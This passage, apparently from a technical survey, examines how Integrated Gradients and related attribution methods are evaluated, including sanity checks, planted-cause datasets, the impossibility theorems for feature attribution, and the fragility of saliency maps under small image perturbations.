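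Earlier the same year, a workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, had reported that trained and random networks produced similar explanations. In their reply, Sundararajan and Taly blamed the dropping of the attributions' signs and the pixels that match the baseline, which receive zero attribution. With a black baseline, these pixels make up nearly 80% of a typical handwritten-digit image. Once signs are dropped, two otherwise unrelated maps have a rank correlation above 0.8 even if only half of their pixels are zero in both.

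Leaving out the black pixels lowered the correlation to about 0.4. Even that correlation had little to do with the network, because both maps contain the same factor, each pixel's change from the baseline. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied a digit by two sets of random numbers, the absolute values of the two products had a correlation of 0.42. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test on the Inception network and also found a rank correlation near zero once the last layer was random.

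For a face and its edited copy, the change from the baseline is the difference between the two images. A classifier with random weights will therefore produce an IG map that looks like a noisy difference map, bright at the hair clip if the edit changed the hair clip. This map is a useful control, because anything that looks the same in it and in the trained classifier's map is no evidence about the trained classifier.

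Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that randomisation is much less useful for ranking methods. Structural similarity, a popular measure, depends on how two maps vary together, patch by patch. Two maps of pure noise have nothing in common, so pure noise gets an almost perfect result. A method therefore seems to do better the more noise it adds.

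Binder and colleagues also show that randomising a network's top layers leaves much of its behaviour intact. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the later layers can't either, so a faithful map should still give the grass low attribution. In a ResNet-34, the class logits before and after randomising a single layer were clearly correlated. An attribution map that changed completely would therefore exaggerate the change in the network.

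*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two changes to the weight-randomization test. One averages out noise in the maps. The other measures how much more complex a map becomes when the weights are random, instead of how similar it stays to the original map. These changes make the test more reliable, but a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

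### Data with a planted cause

The most direct way to deal with the lack of known correct attributions is to build data in which the researcher decides what determines the label. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) puts several objects in one image, such as a shape and a digit, and trains one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. When both networks receive the same image, the attributions should shift from the shape to the digit, and in the published examples they do.

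The paper also found that the results of the randomisation test depend on the task. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, had failed Adebayo and colleagues' tests because its maps hardly changed, but it passed when the image contained several objects.

Shih and colleagues' test with pizzas and stop signs pasted onto scenes was also of this kind. With a baseline of zeros, IG gave the object more than twice as much attribution per pixel as the scene, even when only the scene distinguished the two classes.

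Such a test can still go wrong, because the researcher plants a cause in the data and the classifier may use something else. Hooker and colleagues' artificial data show how easily this happens. To validate ROAR, they generated examples with 16 features,

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

where the label depends only on whether $z$ is positive. Only four entries of $a$ are non-zero, so only four features contain any of the signal $z$. The noise $\eta$ is a single random number that affects all 16 features, while $\epsilon$ is separate noise for each. Removing the other 12 features without retraining quickly lowered a linear classifier's accuracy. Hooker and colleagues conclude that testing without retraining is misleading, because these features are uninformative.

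But the "uninformative" features can help a linear classifier. Take two features, $x_1 = z + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$. The second can't predict the label by itself, yet $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $z$ exactly. A classifier that computes this difference relies on both features and fails without $x_2$. The same happens with 16 features, where the least-squares solution generally gives the 12 "uninformative" ones non-zero weights to cancel the shared noise. IG would give them credit, and a test that counted this as an error would be wrong.

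Experimenters therefore need to check whether the trained classifier relies on the planted cause. If the digit is supposed to be irrelevant, swapping it for other digits in many images should leave the score almost unchanged.

### Do the rankings agree?

The ranking of methods depends on the test. Binder and colleagues compared weight randomisation with an occlusion test, which covers regions with patches from a blurred copy of the image. Guided backpropagation did much worse than IG on randomisation but much better on occlusion. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) describes a finding by Rong and colleagues that even a single test, ROAR, ranks methods differently depending on whether it removes the most relevant or the least relevant pixels first.

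Latent paths show the same pattern. Zaher and colleagues reported that Manifold IG had about a quarter of IG's infidelity on photographs of pets, but Kim and colleagues found that it had a lower, and therefore worse, DiffID than IG on the same dataset with all three classifiers. The two papers used different settings, so the choice of test may not be the only reason their results differ.

The ranking of methods can change with the dataset alone. With ResNet18, IG² has a higher DiffID than IG on ImageNet but a far lower one on flowers. AGI, a method that starts its paths from adversarial examples, scores higher than IG on ImageNet with two of the three classifiers but lower in all six comparisons on pets and flowers. MA-GIG scores higher than IG in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, which is better evidence than a higher score on one dataset. But all nine comparisons used DiffID,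 and the three classifiers are about a decade old.

### Tests for a pair of inputs

When the second input is an edited copy of the first, a deletion test can replace each pixel with its value in the copy, as DAC's hybrid images do, instead of greying or blurring it. The score then starts at $f(x)$ and ends at $f(x')$, and the images at both ends are realistic. The images in between are mixtures of the two, but they are usually closer to real photographs than images with greyed-out patches are.

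ROAR is poorly suited to a single pair of inputs because it needs a whole dataset. Shih and colleagues adapted it to pairs of classes by training a separate classifier for each pair. Baselines from the rival class, whether generated or taken from the training images, did better than a baseline of zeros and better than expected gradients. This result supports choosing the baseline to match the question, but it doesn't show whether the attributions for any particular image are correct.

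Restoring one changed region at a time measures that region's effect directly. If the changes interact, however, the effect depends on what else has already been restored. Suppose the original face has a score of 6 and the edited copy −2, and the score of a partly restored copy is

$$-2 + 5M + 3ME,$$

where $M$ is 1 if the mouth is back to its original state and 0 otherwise, and $E$ is the same for the eyes. The hair clip doesn't appear in the formula.

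| Region | Rise in score if restored first | Rise in score if restored last |
|---|---|---|
| Mouth | 5 | 8 |
| Eyes | 0 | 3 |
| Hair clip | 0 | 0 |

Restoring each region separately suggests that the eyes don't matter, and the effects add up to 5 instead of 8. Restoring each region last gives a total of 11. Averaging the two columns gives 6.5 for the mouth and 1.5 for the eyes, which adds up to the right total here but doesn't show that the eyes matter only when the mouth is smiling. Reporting both columns is better, and takes about two runs of the classifier per region.

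With three or more regions, a change can have no effect when made first or last and still matter when combined with only some of the other changes. Three regions have eight combinations, so trying them all is easy. Ten regions have 1,024, which is still feasible for one image.

These measurements depend on clean edits and unobtrusive seams, so they can't fully replace a test with a known answer. To show that a method separates relevant changes from irrelevant ones, the test needs an edit with a part that is known to be irrelevant. The scores that Kim and colleagues and Zaher and colleagues report for latent paths come from ordinary photographs, for which nobody knows this. A suitable experiment could work as follows:

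1. Collect faces in which smiling and wearing a hair clip are unrelated. Train one classifier to detect smiles and another to detect hair clips.
2. Change only the hair clip in many faces and check that the smile classifier's score hardly moves. Do the reverse for the other classifier.
3. Edit a face so that both the mouth and the hair clip change, with the two changes about equally large in pixels.
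4. Compute attributions for both classifiers on this same pair.
5. Compare the maps with the difference map and with maps from randomised classifiers.

When the classifier changes, the credit should move from the mouth to the hair clip. A difference map always fails this test because it is the same for both classifiers. BB-LIG also fails if the two classifiers' scores rise at the same points along the path, because it uses no other information about the classifier.

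A simpler way to make the hair clip irrelevant would be to black it out before the image reaches the smile classifier, but IG and LIG would then pass automatically because the gradient there is exactly zero. A trained classifier is a harder case, since it can have large gradients at individual pixels of the clip even if a realistic change to the whole clip has no effect. The experiment should therefore record both the sum of the signed attributions over the clip and the sum of their absolute values. For the smile classifier, the signed sum should be close to zero on a path of realistic images. It may not be on IG's straight line, where the clip fades in as a semi-transparent overlay, and the difference between the two signed sums would measure how much the latent path helps.

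## What no choice of baseline or path can repair

A method could pass the test with the smile and hair-clip classifiers and still mislead people who expect its attributions to show what would happen if they undid one change or pushed a feature slightly further. People may also expect two photographs that look the same to get the same map. Attributions meet all these expectations when the score is a weighted sum of the features, but they can fail every one when the score is nonlinear, whatever the baseline and path.

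### Undoing one change

When both features of the score $f = x_1 x_2^2$ go from 0 to 1, the slopes along the straight line are $\alpha^2$ for $x_1$ and $2\alpha^2$ for $x_2$, so IG gives them 1/3 and 2/3. Setting either feature back to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0, so undoing either change has an effect of 1. These two effects add up to 2, but completeness requires the attributions to add up to 1. No complete method can therefore report both effects correctly, whatever path it uses.

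The split follows IG's rule of dividing a product among its features in proportion to their exponents, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn illustrated with $x_1^{100}x_2$. Many smooth scores equal a Taylor series around the baseline, which is a sum of such products. IG applies the rule to each term, then adds each feature's shares into one number. For $2x_1 + x_1x_2^2$, for example, IG gives $x_1$ an attribution of 7/3. Of this, 2 comes from $x_1$ alone and 1/3 depends on $x_2$, but the attribution doesn't show this.

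Interaction methods try to keep the joint effects separate. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) introduces Integrated Hessians, which apply IG twice. The attribution of feature $i$ is itself a function of the input, so one can ask how much feature $j$ contributed to it. For two different features the answer is

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\bigl(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha\,d\beta .$$

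The second derivative measures how the slope for one feature changes as the other feature moves. Each feature also has its own term, $\Gamma_{ii}$, and all the terms add up to the change in score. The table compares them with a direct measurement, which takes four runs of the classifier and equals the score with both changes, minus the scores with each change alone, plus the score with neither.

| Score | Own term, $x_1$ | Own term, $x_2$ | Interaction, $\Gamma_{12}+\Gamma_{21}$ | Interaction, measured directly |
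|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2^2$ | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ | 3/4 | 3/4 | −1/2 | −1 |

The last two rows are the classifier that needs both changes and the one that needs either. IG gives them identical attributions, but the sign of the interaction distinguishes them. The sizes are harder to interpret. In $x_1x_2$ neither feature does anything alone, yet half of the score goes to the features' own terms, because the second application of IG divides each feature's share of the product again. The direct measurement is better for finding how much of the score depends on the combination.

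Integrated Hessians also work poorly on ReLU networks, whose second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the creases, where they don't exist. *SmoothHess* (2023) avoids this problem by smoothing the network's output with Gaussian noise. Averaging the second derivatives at noisy copies of the input would still give zero, so the method computes ordinary gradients at those copies and estimates the interactions from how the gradients vary with the noise. Its results describe the network's behavior near one input, not the change between two. It also needs a number for every pair of features, or about 10 billion for an ImageNet photograph. Dividing the photograph into 256 squares reduces this to 32,640 pairs.

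### Pushing a feature further

Even with a single feature, and so no interactions, an attribution can give the wrong idea of what happens next. Let the feature go from 0 to 1 and compare four scores:

| Score | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 1 |
| $3x - 2x^2$ | 1 | −1 |
| $\min(2x,\ 1)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $x^2 - x$ | 0 | 1 |

Raising the feature from 1 to 1.1 increases the first score to 1.1, lowers the second to 0.88 and leaves the third unchanged. Completeness alone determines these attributions, since one feature must get the whole change in score. No other path could therefore distinguish the first three scores.

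Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this observation into a theorem, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2024. They consider a user who sees the attributions for an input and has to choose between two descriptions of how the score responds near it, such as "rises with feature $j$" and "falls with feature $j$". "Near" means that feature $j$ moves by at most $\delta$ while the other features stay fixed. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct choice among all models that fit the first description, and sensitivity is the same for the second. For every rule that the user might follow,

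$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1 .$$

Flipping a coin scores one half on each, and always giving the first answer scores 1 on one and 0 on the other. In this sense, the attributions are not guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

The theorem applies to methods that satisfy completeness and a form of linearity, which requires that when a score is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. IG and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, both qualify. The theorem also requires the baseline, or at least some of them if there are several, to differ from the input by more than $\delta$ in feature $j$. Finally, the model class must include models that combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

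The proof relies on that last assumption. For any behaviour near the input and any number $\phi$, we can construct a score that depends only on feature $j$, behaves as chosen near the input, and bends further away so that its value at the baseline is $\phi$ lower than at the input. By completeness, the attribution to feature $j$ is then $\phi$. A score that rises with feature $j$ near the input can therefore receive the same attribution as one that falls.

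### Which questions the theorem covers

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to two tasks. One is recourse, such as telling a rejected loan applicant whether raising or lowering some feature would help. The other is checking for spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray, that ought to have no effect. They also criticise an analysis of clinical trials that treated Shapley values near zero as evidence that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The score $x^2 - x$ shows why that inference fails.

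The theorem concerns small movements around one image, so it doesn't show that IG incorrectly divides the difference between a face and its edited copy. Its assumption about the baseline fails if $\delta$ is large enough to include the edited copy's value for a feature. The assumption also fails for pixels that the edit left unchanged, but this hardly helps, because IG gives those pixels zero attribution however the classifier uses them.

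The gradient at the input isn't complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that it can reliably detect whether a score responds to very small movements of a feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore describes the theorem too broadly when it says that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The guarantee for the gradient holds only if the neighbourhood can shrink to suit the model. For a neighbourhood of any fixed width, a ReLU network can be flat at the input and steep just beyond it, in which case the gradient would mislead too.

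The theorem concerns the worst model in a huge class, and training may never produce such a model. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two replies to this objection. The first is an average-case result for the simple scores $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. They state that the attribution at $x = 1$ and the slope there have opposite signs in more than a quarter of cases. The printed proposition seems to omit the condition that the baselines average to zero. With $n = 2$ and a single baseline at 0.8, which meets the printed conditions, the signs disagree only about 2% of the time. The result therefore provides little information about a baseline close to the input.

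Their other reply is an experiment on five tabular datasets and three datasets of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks, took 20 test examples and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether the attributions predicted the direction and size of the response. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets.

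This is good evidence against using IG for recourse on tabular data. The image results are less informative about IG because every method was close to random there, including incomplete ones such as the gradient, so completeness can't be the cause. The image experiment also used single pixels as features and only 20 integration steps, which later measurements on larger image classifiers suggest is too few.

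### Ways around it

The most reliable response is to ask the classifier directly. Bilodeau and colleagues assume a limit $L$ on how fast the score can change and test $n$ random values of a feature within a distance $\delta$. Their test never raises a false alarm, and it detects an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n .$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs of the classifier give a probability of about 92%. For a watermark of ten pixels that can all vary independently, the estimate rises to roughly 20,000 runs, so each extra pixel multiplies the number of runs by about 2.5. Testing a watermark of 100 pixels this way would be infeasible. But fading the whole watermark in and out is a single feature, so a few runs are enough. The approach works best when the user already has a particular change in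 mind.

Restricting the class of models can also help. For linear models, attributions give the local behaviour exactly. Limiting how fast the slope changes helps too, but limiting only how fast the score changes isn't enough, because the counterexamples can satisfy that limit. IG's attribution for a feature, divided by the feature's change, is the average slope along the line. If the slope changes at a rate of at most $K$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the slope at the input differs from this average by at most $K/2$. For $3x - 2x^2$, the slope falls steadily from 3 to −1, so $K$ is 4 and the difference is 2, the largest possible. With $K$ below 2, an average slope of 1 would guarantee that the score was still rising at the input.

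Nobody knows $K$ for an ordinary deep network, but software that computes IG with a right-hand sum already evaluates the gradient at the input as its last point. Reporting that gradient next to the attribution requires no extra computation and would show that $3x - 2x^2$ is falling at the input.

Other researchers have given up some of the axioms. Partly in response to the theorem, *Prospector Heads* (2024) describes a method whose scores for the parts of an input don't have to add up to a prediction. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) rejects completeness and sensitivity as too restrictive and keeps linearity. It defines explanations for functions that are 1 inside a region and 0 outside, then adds these together to explain other models. Dropping completeness takes a method outside the theorem's scope, but its reliability for recourse or any other use still has to be proved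 or tested. Without completeness, the attributions are also no longer shares of a change in score.

### Maps that change while the score stays the same

The curvature that makes an attribution differ from the local slope also makes attribution maps unstable. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs so slightly that people could not see the difference. The predicted classes stayed the same and the classifier's confidence barely changed, but the maps changed dramatically. For a photograph of a truck, the alteration could shift the map's emphasis to a cloud above it. IG was the hardest to manipulate of the three attribution methods compared.

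Random noise also changed the rankings. After each pixel value was raised or lowered at random by 8 brightness levels, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This measure is strict, because moving a bright spot by one pixel counts as a complete miss, and the overall shape of the maps did not change much. The result is therefore a reason to distrust the ranking of single pixels more than the broad regions in a map.

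Deliberate changes to an image can alter its map more. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered images so that each one's map closely resembled a map they had chosen, such as a cat's map for a photograph of a dog. This worked for six explanation methods, including IG. The classifications did not change, and the network's outputs typically moved by only about a thousandth. Completeness doesn't prevent this, because it fixes only the sum of the attributions.

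The explanation is geometric. All inputs with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Moving along a curved part of the surface turns the gradient without changing the score. A step of length 0.1 turns the perpendicular by about half a degree on a circle of radius 10, but by 57 degrees on a circle of radius 0.1. Dombrowski and colleagues prove more generally that, for networks with smooth activation functions, the gradient's direction changes by at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. In ReLU networks, the surface is made of flat pieces joined at creases, where the gradient can jump.

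The bound applies to the gradient at a single input, whereas IG averages gradients along a line. If the baseline stays fixed, a small change to the input moves the image at position $\alpha$ by only $\alpha$ times that change, so the gradients near the baseline are hardly affected. This may be why IG proved harder to manipulate.

Ghorbani and colleagues don't conclude that the attribution methods are broken, because the gradient correctly describes the network at both inputs and the network responds differently at each. That reasoning is sound, but it doesn't help a doctor who sees different maps for two scans that look identical. Each map may be correct for its own scan, but neither supports a general statement about what the classifier looks for.

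Attributions can also change when a network is retrained. If two features carry the same information, one network may rely on the first and another on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can simultaneously be faithful to each model, stay stable across equally good models and order every pair of features. Averaging attributions over many networks gives such features roughly equal scores, but the average doesn't explain why one particular classifier changed its decision.

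### Do smoothing and latent paths help?

Dombrowski and colleagues propose replacing each ReLU by a smooth curve, softplus, while computing the map:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\bigl(1 + e^{\beta z}\bigr).$$

A smaller $\beta$ rounds the creases more. With $\beta$ around 1, the maps for the manipulated images were again close to the original maps. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image worked about as well but required 10 to 50 times as many gradients. Both remedies remained much more robust even against manipulations that took the smoothing into account.

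The drawback is that the map now describes a slightly different network. At $z = 0$ a ReLU outputs 0, while softplus with $\beta = 1$ outputs about 0.69, and such differences can accumulate over many layers. IG on the smoothed network adds up to that network's change in score, so one should compare the sum with the original classifier's change in score. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) identifies another drawback. An explanation that must hold over a larger neighbourhood keeps fewer features, because many details that affect the classifier don't persist across it.

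Another remedy is to train the network differently. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that networks that are more resistant to adversarial examples have gradient maps in which the structures of the image are easier to recognise. One can also train a network so that its attributions for an image and for altered copies of that image are similar. Both approaches produce a new classifier, so they can't explain a decision that an existing one has already made.

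Latent paths might help because imperceptible alterations usually move an image off the data manifold, and encoding the image can remove them. Zaher and colleagues found that an attack on IG changed Manifold IG's maps much less than IG's. They also measured the largest change in each method's map under small perturbations, which was 0.17 for Manifold IG and 0.87 for IG on pet images. However, this measure is in absolute units, so it would favor a method with smaller attributions.

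These results leave the main question open because none of the attacks targeted Manifold IG itself. A latent path can also cross regions where the classifier's score curves sharply. Kim and colleagues point out that Enhanced IG and Manifold IG choose their paths without regard to the score, and that these paths often cross such noisy regions.

Some of the stability may hide a real difference. If the encoder removes an alteration, the decoded path and the map stay nearly the same. But the classifier received the altered image, and its response to that image may have changed in the way Ghorbani and colleagues describe. The map would not show that change because it explains the classifier's response to the reconstruction.

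A simple check for a face and its edited copy is to add faint random noise to the face, keep the copy fixed, and recompute the attributions. If the path is latent, the noisy photograph and its reconstruction should also be classified separately, because comparing their scores reveals any effect the encoder removed. The attribution totals for the mouth and the hair clip matter more than how their pixels rank. If those totals change substantially while the score does not, the original map can't be used to tell which of the two changes moved the decision.
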